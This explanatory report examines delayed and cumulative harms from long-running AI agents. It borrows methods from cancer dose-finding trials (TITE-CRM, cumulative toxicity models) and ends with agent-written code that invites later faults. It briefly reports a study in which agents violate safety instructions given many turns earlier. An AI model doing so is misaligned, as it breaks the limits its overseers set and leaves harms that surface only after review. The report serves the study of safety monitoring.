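# Delayed and Cumulative Harms from Long-Running AI Agents

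## What are delayed and cumulative harms?

Delayed harms from AI agents appear only after an agent has finished its work, and cumulative harms build up from many steps that would each be harmless alone. A software change can pass every test on the day an agent makes it and stop a payment system six weeks later. The problem grows as people leave agents to work alone for longer, because a check at the end mostly finds what has already gone wrong.

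Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Qi, Li and colleagues, in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), also require lasting objectives, plans over several steps, and adjustment to results. Tools are the part that matters for delayed harm because they let an agent change things outside the conversation, and those changes remain after it stops.

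A *run* is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from the first instruction until the agent stops, and it can contain many tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, use "episode" for one complete attempt at one task, so a run that clears two hundred repair requests contains two hundred episodes. They also distinguish the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and memory and restarts it after errors. An agent may break an instruction it received a week earlier because the harness dropped that instruction from memory.

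### Clock time and human working time

The *granted horizon* is the clock time an agent may work without a person checking it. People set it deliberately or by leaving a default unchanged. It is easy to confuse with the better-known *task time horizon*, a measure of ability from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

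Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives agents the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where t is the human time for the task and a and b are numbers fitted to each agent. The task time horizon is the t at which P equals one half, that is, where log t = a/b. The agent's own working time appears nowhere in the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* answers the common misreading with a plain no: the figure is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

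Anthropic compared how long tasks take people with how long its coding agent works between stops. By METR's estimate, the model Claude Opus 4.5 completed half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Those stretches already look short compared with other reports. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* describes an advertising company whose coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Claude took 11 days, with limited human guidance, to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a job people had expected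 to take years. The Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), a post from a rival effort to do the same, confirms that the proof is complete. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step immediately, so an error is unlikely to surface late in the proof, but most company software has no such checker.

Either horizon can be longer than the other. One agent may finish a task that would take a person five hours in twenty minutes and then stop. Another may work for ten days on small jobs that would each take a person under an hour. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so the second agent could have a task time horizon of an hour or two and a granted horizon of 240 hours. Its owners would learn little about the risk of those ten days from its task time horizon.

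The measure is also less reliable for long tasks. In May 2026 METR marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its existing tasks. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. A tenfold increase in the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the figures for 26 AI models and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. It is also unclear how much supervision a very long task time horizon would assume. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) asks whether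 a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with a manager's usual feedback or with none.

Other measures in human hours have the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This estimate measures how difficult a task the agents can complete, not how long anyone should leave them alone.

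### Late onset, accumulation and compounding

Harm can arrive late or build up in different ways, and the differences decide which kind of review has a chance of catching it.

*Late onset* is harm that a single action causes after a delay. For example, an agent replaces a permanent access key with one that expires after six weeks. The service works until the key expires, then stops. Someone reviewing the run when it ends sees a working service and misses the problem, unless they happen to notice the expiry date and consider its effect.

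*Cumulative harm* comes from many actions together, none of which would cause it alone. Suppose an agent makes two hundred improvements to an online shop, and each slows the checkout page by a hundredth of a second. Together they add two seconds, and the payment provider drops any request that takes longer than that. A reviewer who judged each change separately would correctly approve all two hundred. Anthropic rated almost a million single tool calls (one use of one tool by an agent) for risk and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but it notes that it could not reconstruct how these actions combined into longer sequences, so the low rate is little evidence that their combined effects are safe. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on chatbots and their users' emotions, also describes harms that arise only through gradual exposure, and adds that the timescale affects whether the person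 can perceive the harm at all.

A *compounding error* is an error that makes later errors more likely or larger. For example, at the start of a data project an agent might mistake a column of euro prices for dollars and record the mistake in its working notes. It then builds a sales forecast on the wrong figures and writes tests that confirm them. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how an agent that makes an early mistake makes its next decisions from an altered state and feeds its own flawed results back into later steps. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step makes one error on average in 100 steps. If the first error raises the chance to 5% for every step after it, the average is about 2.5.

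Accumulation and compounding look alike from outside because both cause more trouble the longer a run lasts, but undoing the first step has different effects. When harm has accumulated, as on the shop's checkout page, undoing that step makes the page a hundredth of a second faster, which may or may not be enough. Correcting the first error in the sales forecast also corrects most of what the agent built on it, because that error compounded. Early checking therefore helps much more against compounding, while accumulation calls for measuring the total. One run can contain both. Qi and colleagues list compounding and delay together among the risks of long tasks, and give gradual financial loss as an example of a harm that is late and hard to attribute.

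### A ten-day run and what follows it

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its software for ten days. On day 3, the agent rewrites the billing code for customers who change plans mid-quarter, and the new version charges them twice for the overlap. That code runs only when the quarter closes, on day 40.

| Day | What happens | What a reviewer would see on that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | Sensible first repairs and passing tests. The fault does not exist yet |
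| 3 | The fault enters the billing program | No review takes place |
| 10 | The run ends | A finished list of repairs and passing tests. The faulty line sits among thousands of other changed lines |
| 40 | The quarter closes and the program overcharges 600 customers | No review takes place |
| 45 | A few customers complain | Invoices that went out on time, no error messages, and about as many complaints as after any billing date |
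| 55 | An accountant compares the complaints and traces them to the change of day 3 | The harm and its cause |

The *onset delay* is the time between an action and the harm it causes, here the 37 days from day 3 to day 40. The *discovery delay* is the time between a harm and someone noticing it, here the 15 days from day 40 to day 55. The two delays call for different remedies. Better tests, or a trial run of the quarterly billing, would reveal the fault sooner, while closer attention to complaints would shorten only the discovery delay. Either delay can be close to zero. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives the example of a lost directory that held the only copy of a long experiment. The harm is complete when the directory disappears, and the discovery delay lasts until somebody looks for the results. People can also notice a harm before they find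 its cause. Everyone sees a website go down, but it may take weeks to connect the outage with an agent's change. In the billing case, the accountant notices the harm and finds its cause on the same day, day 55.

The *observation window* is the period, counted from the start of a run, during which people look for harms. In the billing example, the fault occurs on day 3, the harm begins on day 40 after an onset delay of 37 days, and people discover it on day 55 after a discovery delay of 15 days. Windows of 10 and 30 days end before the harm begins. A window of 45 days includes the harm but ends before anyone discovers it, so the record shows no harm. People record the harm correctly only if the window extends to day 55.

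If the company stops tracking the run on day 30, before its outcome is known, the run is *censored*. The company can accurately report no harm by day 30, but it would be guessing if it reported that the run caused no harm at all. The advertising executive whose agents worked for 36 to 48 hours told Digiday that they were "not making mistakes", which can only refer to mistakes that had surfaced by the time of the interview.

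Treating censored runs as clean makes agents look safer than they are. Suppose the company uses a 60-day window and has records of twenty runs. Ten have been followed for the whole window, and two of those caused harm. The other ten started ten days ago and have shown no harm so far. Two harms in twenty runs is 10%, but this treats ten incomplete observations as harm-free. Dropping the recent runs gives two in ten, or 20%, but discards the little information they provide. A compromise is to give each run a *follow-up weight*, the fraction of a full observation it counts as. In the simplest scheme, a harm-free run followed for 10 of the 60 days counts as one sixth, so the ten recent runs together count as about 1.7 and the estimate becomes 2 in 11.7, or 17%. The scheme assumes that harms are spread evenly over the window. Faults like the billing one violate that assumption badly, because the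 first 39 days of follow-up give no information about them.

The last of these terms, *hazard*, is the chance per unit of time that a failure or harm occurs, given that none has occurred so far. With a constant hazard of 1% a day, a system has a 90% chance of getting through 10 days without harm and a 58% chance of getting through 55. The billing fault has a hazard of practically zero until day 39 and close to one on day 40, so a long period without harm doesn't show that the system is safe.

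Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, apply the idea to the steps of a run. They study agents that violate a safety instruction given many turns earlier, with no attacker involved, and observed this at a rate of 11.5% with GPT-5.5. They also prove that if the hazard h_k at each step k is at least some a_k, and the sum of the a_k grows without limit, the chance of staying safe falls to zero as the run continues. This is because the chance of no violation in n steps is the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_n), which is at most e^−(a_1 + … + a_n). The chance can fall to zero even if the hazard shrinks during the run. With h_k = 1/(k+1), for example, the chance of n safe steps is 1/(n+1). If the hazard shrinks faster, as with h_k = 1/(k+1)², the chance never drops below one half. The theorem does not limit how long the fall takes. A hazard of 0.001/k also meets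 the condition, but the chance of staying safe would take more than 10^300 steps to fall to one half. For a ten-day run, the measured size of the hazard therefore matters far more than its behaviour over an infinite run.

### Why compare agents with cancer drugs?

Doctors who test a new cancer drug for the first time also raise an exposure step by step while some of the outcomes are pending. They give the first few patients a low dose and watch for a *dose-limiting toxicity* (DLT), a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. If few patients suffer one, the next group gets more. But some side effects arrive months later or grow with repeated doses, and new patients need treatment while earlier ones are still under observation, so statisticians have designed trials that can continue on incomplete follow-up. A company that lets its agents work for two hours, then two days,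 then ten is in a similar position, with the granted horizon as the dose, each run as a patient and a serious harm as the DLT. Users already raise the exposure on short experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by a user's 750th session. (Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they have not simply stopped watching.)

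The comparison with drugs is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. A drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial, but companies replace their models and harnesses every few months, so records of older runs may describe an agent that nobody uses any more. A faulty line of code stays until someone removes it, whereas the body clears most drugs. Two runs on the same software can also damage each other's work, while a drug given to one patient in a trial doesn't usually affect the others. Finally, it is unclear whether the length of a run works like a dose, because an agent can do more harm in one minute with the right password than in ten days without it.

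## How do cancer trials set doses when side effects appear late or build up?

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. Its main purpose is to find the *maximum tolerated dose* (MTD), the highest dose at which the share of patients with a dose-limiting toxicity stays near or below a target, which is between 15% and 30% in the cancer trials discussed here. Doctors choose a few dose levels in advance and move between them as results come in. These trials usually enroll 10 to 50 patients (Zhou and Ji, 2020, *Statistical Frameworks for Time-to-Event Dose-Finding Designs*), so one bad outcome can change the dose for every later patient.

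In the traditional 3+3 design, three patients receive a dose. If none has a DLT, the next three get a higher dose, and if one does, three more get the same dose. Once two patients at a dose have had a DLT, the trial goes no higher. With so few patients, the outcome depends heavily on chance. Even if every side effect appears immediately, a trial testing a dose that causes a DLT in 40% of patients has about a 31% chance of moving on to a higher one.

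Any such rule also needs a date by which a patient's outcome counts as known. Wages, Chiuzan and Panageas (2018) explain in *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* that trials have traditionally counted only the DLTs of the first treatment cycle, which generally lasts 28 days. This suited conventional chemotherapy, whose severe side effects tend to appear early. But patients usually go on to further cycles, and under this convention a liver failure on day 40 has no effect on the choice of dose.

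### What the first cycle misses

The problem is clearest in immunotherapy. Nivolumab releases a brake on the immune system, which can then attack healthy organs as well as the tumour. Wages and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients who took the drug. The median time to a side effect ranged from 5.0 weeks for the skin to 15.1 weeks for the kidneys, so even for the skin, more than half of the affected patients had their first reaction after a 28-day window would have closed. With pembrolizumab, a similar drug, the medians ranged from 1.3 months for hepatitis to 3.5 months for diarrhoea. The nivolumab figures include mild reactions, so they don't show how many DLTs a short window would miss.

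For *Phase I trials of molecularly targeted agents* (2011), Postel-Vinay and colleagues reviewed the records of 445 patients in 36 trials at two cancer centres. The trials tested targeted agents, drugs that act on particular molecules and that patients usually take for long periods. Of the severe side effects (grade 3 or 4 on a scale where 5 is death), 57% came after the first treatment cycle.

The patients had 24 severe side effects in 445 first cycles and 33 in 1,121 later cycles. Later cycles account for most of the harm because there were two and a half times as many. The study estimated the risk of a severe side effect at 3% in cycles 1 to 6 and almost zero afterwards, and it found no cumulative toxicity. Most of this harm probably came from continued exposure to a fairly steady risk. A patient who stopped after one cycle would have avoided much of it, but stopping would not help a patient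 whose kidney damage was already developing.

Other collections show a similar amount of late harm. Postel-Vinay, Collette and Paoletti (2014), in *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities*, pooled 54 trials of targeted drugs with 2,084 patients and counted 936 severe side effects in the first cycle and 1,087 in later ones. For 18.6% of the patients, the first severe side effect came after the first cycle. Welsh, Spicer and Sarker (2018), in *Delayed adverse events in phase I trials*, studied 127 patients at one British centre. Among those with a grade 3 side effect, about 60% had their first one after the first cycle. The share was nearly the same for combinations with conventional chemotherapy (58%) as for targeted drugs (60%), so the old first-cycle window may not have suited chemotherapy as well as people assumed.

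In some trials, late side effects led doctors to set a lower dose than early side effects had suggested. *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* (de Haan, van Werkhoven and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the drug veliparib with radiotherapy to the chest wall. Based on early side effects alone, the maximum tolerated dose was 200 mg twice a day. It was lowered to 50 mg after late side effects began to appear a year after treatment had ended. In a trial of olaparib, a related drug, with radiotherapy and the antibody cetuximab, severe late effects appeared at six months. The doctors recommended 25 mg, although the early side effects had suggested 50 mg.

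A longer window would catch more of these effects, but doctors would have to wait longer for results. Lin and Yuan (2018), in *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials*, calculate that if the window is three months and three patients become available each month, six more will arrive on average while the doctors wait for the results of the first three. A trial that requires complete follow-up must turn those six away. Zhou and Ji point out that many of these patients have no other treatment, and that their disease may be getting worse quickly. Statisticians therefore looked for a way to choose the next dose while some outcomes are still unknown.

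### One curve for all the doses

Most of their solutions build on the *continual reassessment method* (CRM), which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher published in 1990. The 3+3 design looks only at the current dose. The CRM draws a curve through all the doses, so that a patient at one dose also tells the doctors something about the others. The curve often has the form

F(d, β) = d^exp(β),

where F is the chance of a DLT, d is a number between 0 and 1 that labels the dose level, and β is the one unknown. Before the trial, the statisticians guess the chance of a DLT at each dose and use these guesses as the labels. At β = 0 the exponent is 1 and the curve simply returns the guesses. As results come in, the exponent moves and all the doses shift together:

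| Chance of a DLT | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As guessed (exponent 1) | 5% | 10% | 18% | 30% | 45% |
| Drug safer than guessed (exponent 2) | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 20% |
| Drug more toxic than guessed (exponent ½) | 22% | 32% | 42% | 55% | 67% |

The dose closest to a 25% target is dose 4 in the top row, dose 5 in the middle row and dose 1 in the bottom row.

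The method estimates β using the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the outcomes seen so far, given a value of β. The likelihood is the product of F for each patient who had a DLT and 1 − F for each patient who did not. The method combines it with a prior distribution for β, commonly a bell curve centred on 0, and uses the resulting average as its estimate of β. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, and the calculation is repeated after that patient's outcome. Trial teams usually add safety limits, such as a ban on skipping untried doses.

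A curve with one adjustable number will rarely match the true relationship between dose and toxicity exactly. Liu, Yin and Yuan (2013), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation Dose Finding with Continual Reassessment Method and Delayed Toxicity*, note that under certain conditions the CRM still converges on the right dose when the curve is wrong. They are more concerned about missing outcomes. If a doctor runs the CRM on only the known outcomes and ignores patients still under observation, the data will contain too high a proportion of DLTs. A DLT becomes known the day it happens, while a patient who will never have one stays "unknown" until the observation window closes. Liu and colleagues prove that this bias always makes the drug look more toxic than it is.

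### Counting unfinished patients

In *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (2000), Cheung and Chappell proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), which became the standard way to handle late side effects. It lets patients enter the trial at any time and partially counts those still under observation, with a weight based on how long each has been followed.

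Lin and Yuan give a derivation that shows what the weight means. Suppose a patient receives a dose that causes a DLT within the window with probability p, and has had none so far. Either the patient will not have a DLT at all, with probability 1 − p, or the patient will have one that has not arrived yet. The second case has probability p(1 − w), where w is the chance that a DLT, if one is coming, would have shown up by now. Adding the two gives

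1 − p + p(1 − w) = 1 − wp.

The choice of w reflects an assumption about when DLTs occur. The usual assumption is that they are equally likely at any moment of a window of length T, so a patient followed for time t has w = t/T. This means w rises from 0 at the start of the window, when the patient contributes a factor of 1 and so adds no information, to 1 at the end, when the factor is the ordinary 1 − p.

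van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues (2020), in *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, write the full weighted likelihood for J patients as

L(β) = ∏ [w_j F(x_j, β)]^(y_j) · [1 − w_j F(x_j, β)]^(1 − y_j), for j = 1 to J,

where x_j is the dose of patient j, and y_j is 1 if the patient has had a DLT and 0 if not. A patient with a DLT gets full weight at once. Lin and Yuan criticise the original method for giving such patients only partial weight until their window closes. In this formula the point makes no difference, because the weight of a patient with a DLT multiplies the whole product by a constant and leaves the estimate of β where it was.

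For example, six patients might receive the same dose, with no DLTs so far. If doctors have followed them for 12, 12, 8, 6, 4 and 2 weeks of a 12-week window, their weights are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. Together they count as 3.67 patients with complete follow-up.

Now suppose toxicity tends to come late, so only a quarter of DLTs appear in the first half of the window. Weights of (t/T)² describe this pattern. The two patients with complete follow-up still count as 1 each, but the other weights drop to 0.44, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.03, and the total falls to 2.83.

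The difference looks small until it meets a decision. Add a seventh patient, who has had a DLT, and estimate the risk at this dose as one DLT divided by the effective number of patients:

| Treatment of the four unfinished patients | Effective patients | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 33% |
| Weight (t/T)² | 3.83 | 26% |
| Weight t/T | 4.67 | 21% |
| Counted as complete | 7 | 14% |

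Dividing by a sum of weights is a shortcut that Lin and Yuan justify mathematically. For a single dose, the exact formula gives 27% instead of 26% and 22% instead of 21%. Their own design uses the shortcut. It divides the possible risks into bands of equal width and finds the band most likely to contain the true risk. If that band is below the target band, the dose goes up. If it is above, the dose goes down. Otherwise, the dose stays the same. With a target band of 25% to 35%, the results from these seven patients raise the dose under the weights t/T but leave it unchanged under (t/T)², only because the two sets of weights make different assumptions about when side effects appear.

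### Choosing the weights

Trial teams can set the weights to reflect when they expect side effects to appear. In the Netherlands Cancer Institute's trials of olaparib with radiotherapy, De Haan and colleagues let the weight rise from 0 at the start of treatment to 0.5 three months after treatment ended, and then more slowly to 1, a full observation, at one year. Van Werkhoven and colleagues explain that the team expected roughly equal numbers of early DLTs, such as damage to the blood, and late ones, such as inflammation of the lungs.

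A patient at the three-month mark therefore counts for half, where t/T would give about a quarter. Weights that account for late toxicity can be less cautious than the simple ones, as they were here because the team expected half of the DLTs to come early. To limit the harm if that was wrong, the protocols allowed the dose to rise only one level at a time, and only after at least three patients at the level below had completed three months of follow-up after treatment. The dose could fall by any number of levels. In the lung cancer trial, a patient who took less than 80% of the planned olaparib and had no DLT was given weight only up to the last day of full treatment, so that people who had barely taken the drug could not make it look safe.

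A trial of another drug with radiotherapy, for head and neck cancer, gave early follow-up even more weight. In *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders*, Patel, Brock and colleagues (2024) gave a patient without a DLT a weight of 60% at 8 weeks after radiotherapy, 80% at 12 weeks and 100% at 52 weeks. With a 52-week window, t/T would give 15% at 8 weeks. The last forty weeks add only a fifth of the weight, although the team chose the long window because it expected late toxicity. The trial can hardly check these weights as it runs, because with at most 60 patients in the dose-finding part and a target DLT rate of 25%, it should produce around fifteen DLTs, which is very few for estimating when DLTs occur.

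Lin and Yuan found in simulations that plain t/T weights did well even when DLTs did not arrive evenly, and they report that Cheung and Chappell recommended them as a default for the same reason. Another option is to estimate the timing from the trial's own data. Liu and colleagues treat the unknown outcomes as missing data and fill them in. If a patient has had no DLT so far, the chance that one will still come within the window is

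p(1 − w) / (1 − wp).

If p is 30% and DLTs are spread evenly over the 12 weeks, a patient with no DLT by week 2 has a 26% chance of having one later, and a patient with none by week 8 has a 12.5% chance. A computer uses these probabilities to draw an outcome for each patient still under observation, re-estimates the dose curve and the timing of DLTs from the completed data, and repeats the process many times. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, this method treated patients more safely and found the MTD more often than the alternatives did.

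Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method*, also learn the timing from the data. In their simulations, the share of patients who received more than the MTD fell from 34.0% with TITE-CRM to 20.2%, with equal accuracy in finding the right dose. But this result can't be used as evidence for adaptive weights, because their method counts patients less as evidence of safety the longer they go without a DLT. It sets each unfinished patient's weight to the chance that a DLT is still to come, which falls as follow-up gets longer. A patient who completes the whole window without a DLT gets a weight of 0 and drops out of the calculation.

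The standard method, TITE-CRM, fully counts a patient who completes follow-up without a DLT. Ameyor and colleagues state that TITE-CRM, like the adaptive method, gives completed patients a weight of 0. This contradicts the formula that van Werkhoven and colleagues use, so the comparison may not have been with the real TITE-CRM. For the six patients without a DLT, the standard weights total 3.67. In Ameyor and colleagues' simplified case, the adaptive weight is 1 − t/T and the total is 2.33, most of it from the patients with the shortest follow-up. A method that gives little weight to its best evidence of safety will tend to overestimate toxicity and keep doses low. That alone could reduce overdosing, whether or not the method had learned anything about timing.

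### When patients arrive faster than side effects

The main danger of TITE-CRM arises when enrolment is fast and toxicity is late, because it then raises the dose too aggressively, according to *Practical modifications to the time to event continual reassessment method*. For example, suppose a dose causes a DLT in 40% of patients, always between weeks 9 and 12 of a 12-week window, and one new patient arrives each week. After eight weeks, the eight patients have been followed for 8, 7, 6 and so on down to 1 week, and none has had a DLT. Their weights, t/T, add up to 3, so the model treats them as three patients with complete follow-up and no DLT, which supports raising the dose. But the follow-up contains no information, because no DLT could have happened yet, and about three of the eight patients will go on to have one.

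If a patient arrives only every four weeks, the same drug is less dangerous. After eight weeks only two patients have been under observation, with a total weight of 1, and the first of them finishes the window just as the fourth patient arrives. Liu and colleagues conclude that toxicity is "late" only relative to the speed of enrolment, and they measure the problem by the length of the window divided by the average time between arrivals. The ratio is 12 in the fast example and 3 in the slow one. They were designing a trial with a ratio of about 9, in which three patients a month would join and each would need three months of observation. (A company that starts an agent run every day and watches each one for two months has a ratio of about 60.)

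An obvious response is to pause enrollment. Van Werkhoven and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a pause could be worthwhile. The doctors choose a dose twice, first assuming that every unfinished patient will have a DLT, then assuming that none will. If the dose is the same both times, waiting has no benefit. In the seven-patient example, the final count could range from one DLT in seven (14%) to five in seven (71%), so a pause might well change the decision. If three of the seven had already had a DLT, the range would be 43% to 100%, and the doctors could lower the dose immediately.

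The worst case in this test is often very unlikely. At a dose with a 30% risk and evenly spread DLTs, the chance that all four unfinished patients will have one is about 0.1%, and the chance that none will is 41%. Bekele and colleagues (2008) therefore base the pause on predicted probabilities. Their method, as van Werkhoven and colleagues describe it, suspends enrolment when the predicted risk of toxicity for future patients is too high, and enrolment can resume once further follow-up has lowered the prediction. Such a pause protects patients most when toxicities come near the end of the window and new patients arrive quickly, but it lengthens the trial and loses some of the time that TITE-CRM was meant to save. It also protects patients less if the model assumes that DLTs are evenly spread and they actually come late, because the model will then underestimate the risk to patients still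 under observation.

Some trials use a fixed delay instead of a calculation. In CHARIOT, a British trial that combines radiotherapy, chemotherapy and a new drug for oesophageal cancer, doctors treat three patients and follow all of them for the full 24-week window before any increase in dose. After that, they enrol patients one at a time. The early wait delays the trial by about half a year, but it tests the starting dose without assuming when DLTs occur within those 24 weeks.

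### Which design works best?

Researchers compare these designs almost entirely by simulation. They invent a drug with known risks, run thousands of simulated trials, and count how often each design finds the right dose and how many simulated patients it harms. The results mostly show that designs that use partial follow-up do better than simple counting rules. Van Werkhoven and colleagues cite comparisons in which TITE-CRM outperformed both the 3+3 design and the "rolling six", a rule that allows up to six patients at a dose while outcomes are pending. TITE-CRM found the MTD more accurately than the rolling six without exposing more patients to toxic doses.

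Researchers agree less on whether a trial needs to fit a curve across doses at all. Lin and Yuan's *model-assisted* design estimates the risk at each dose separately, and the team can print a table of every possible decision before the trial starts. In their simulations, it outperformed more complicated designs that fit a curve. But *Dose Finding Studies for Therapies with Late-Onset Toxicities* (Barnett and colleagues, 2021) compared eight designs, both with minimal stopping rules and with the full set that a real trial would use, and those that fit a curve generally did better. A modified TITE-CRM and a design that uses only the interval in which a DLT occurs, not its exact date, had the best overall balance between finding the correct dose and keeping the trial short.

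Barnett and colleagues' comparison is the more useful of the two for choosing a method, because its main purpose was to compare existing designs, while Lin and Yuan were introducing a new one. Even so, a simulated trial contains only the toxicity patterns its programmers thought of. Van Werkhoven and colleagues tell trial teams to simulate their own trial with their own enrolment rate, window and weights, and warn that a team's first TITE-CRM trial takes several months to design. That design time may help explain why simpler methods persist. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus*, a review, found that more than 80% of the articles it covered still treat toxicity as a yes-or-no outcome, which trials often define as a severe side effect in the first cycle.

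### Side effects that build up

A longer window and better weights help with side effects that take time to appear, but with some drugs, tolerable doses add up to an intolerable total. *Pegylated liposomal mitomycin C prodrug enhances tolerance of mitomycin C* reports a phase I trial in which no patient had a DLT, so by the trial's own definition it never reached an MTD and the dose could have kept rising. But after several cycles, patients at the higher doses developed long-lasting shortages of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and the doctors stopped raising the dose at 3.5 mg/kg. Patients who left treatment because of low platelets had received a median total of 9.5 mg/kg, compared with 4.5 mg/kg for those who left for other reasons, mainly tumour growth. The researchers put the highest tolerable total at 10 to 12 mg/kg, though individual limits evidently vary, since some patients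 had trouble at 8.5 mg/kg and others received more than 15.

The best-known example is doxorubicin, a widely used chemotherapy drug that damages the heart muscle. Swain, Whaley and Ewer (2003) estimated from three trials that heart failure affects about 5% of patients by a lifetime total of 400 mg per square metre of body surface, 26% by 550 mg and 48% by 700 mg. Doctors therefore track and limit each patient's lifetime total. A trial that monitored patients only during the first cycle would detect almost none of this damage, however carefully it weighted them.

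Statisticians have also modelled repeated doses directly. Wages and colleagues point to a method by Braun and colleagues that searches for an acceptable dose and schedule together, based on the time until toxicity. In the models of Braun, Thall and colleagues, each administration of the drug brings its own hazard, which changes with time, and the hazards add up. If a patient receives the drug on days s₁, s₂, …, s_k, the total hazard on day t is

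h(t) = g(t − s₁) + g(t − s₂) + … + g(t − s_k),

where g(u) is the hazard that one administration causes u days later, and g is zero before the administration takes place. The chance of a toxicity by day t is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the area under h up to that day.

Suppose the hazard from one dose rises linearly to 0.5% a day on day 7, then falls linearly to zero on day 28. If a patient gets four doses a week apart, the hazards overlap and add up. The total reaches 0.5% a day on day 7 and 0.83% on day 14, stays at 1% from day 21 to day 28, and falls to zero by day 49. If a patient gets the same four doses four weeks apart, the hazard peaks at 0.5% a day on days 7, 35, 63 and 91, and returns to zero between peaks.

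| Chance of a toxicity by | Four weekly doses | Four doses, four weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Day 28 | 18% | 7% |
| Day 56 | 24% | 13% |
| Day 112 | 24% | 24% |

Both schedules end at the same risk because both patients receive four doses and the hazards add. A trial with a 28-day window and a target of 15% would reject the weekly schedule and accept the four-weekly one.

The sum accounts for repeated exposure, but it underestimates the risk of doxorubicin at high total doses. If every milligram added the same hazard, a risk of 5% at 400 mg would grow to about 7% at 550 mg and 9% at 700 mg, far below the estimates of 26% and 48%. A patient who reaches 400 mg unharmed faces a risk of roughly 22% over the next 150 mg and, if still unharmed, 30% over the 150 mg after that. Earlier doses have weakened the heart, so later ones do more damage. To describe this, g would have to grow with the total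 dose already received. The simple sum describes many separate chances of harm, any one of which could be enough by itself. Strictly cumulative harm, like that from the two hundred small delays on the shop's checkout page, needs a model in which the hazard depends on the total so far.

Neither the total dose nor the size of each dose is enough to tell how dangerous a schedule is. In the head and neck trial, two dose levels give patients the same total, one as 40 mg twice a day for 20 days and the other as 80 mg twice a day for 10 days. Patel and colleagues could not say in advance whether the longer exposure or the stronger one would be more toxic. The doctors suspected the stronger one but had no clear evidence. The trial therefore fits a separate curve for each possible order of toxicity, starts with a probability of one half on each order, and uses whichever one the patients' results make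 more likely.

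## Does code written by agents cause trouble that shows up only later?

Damage to software can accumulate, with each change leaving the program less able to withstand the next. A program that passes all its tests probably does what its owners want today, but the tests don't show how hard it will be to change next month or whether it contains a fault that no test triggers.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of code that works but invites later mistakes. Opus 4.7 wrote a command-line program with seven options, such as --role, each of which users can type with a space or an equals sign. The agent wrote a separate branch for each form of each option, fourteen in all, instead of one shared piece of code that reads every option. If the owners later decided that only some users may choose the administrator role, the next agent might add this check to the branch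 for the space but overlook the one for the equals sign. All the old tests would still pass, and anyone who typed the equals sign could become an administrator.

Researchers rarely measure the delayed harms of agent-written code directly, such as hours lost on later changes, changes that fail, and break-ins. Complexity, duplicated lines, and warnings from automated code checks are proxies that matter only to the extent that they lead to such harms.

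### Agents that extend their own code

Orlanski and colleagues built a benchmark of 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a description. At each later checkpoint, it gets its earlier code and a description of new features to add, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, then has to add two more programming languages, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally another three languages. An agent that designed its first version for Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

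The descriptions specify only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it at later checkpoints. The agent never sees the tests. A checkpoint counts as *strictly* solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, and as solved *in isolation* if it passes all of that checkpoint's new tests. For the *core* solve rate, the program needs to pass only the tests for behaviour that the description states or shows.

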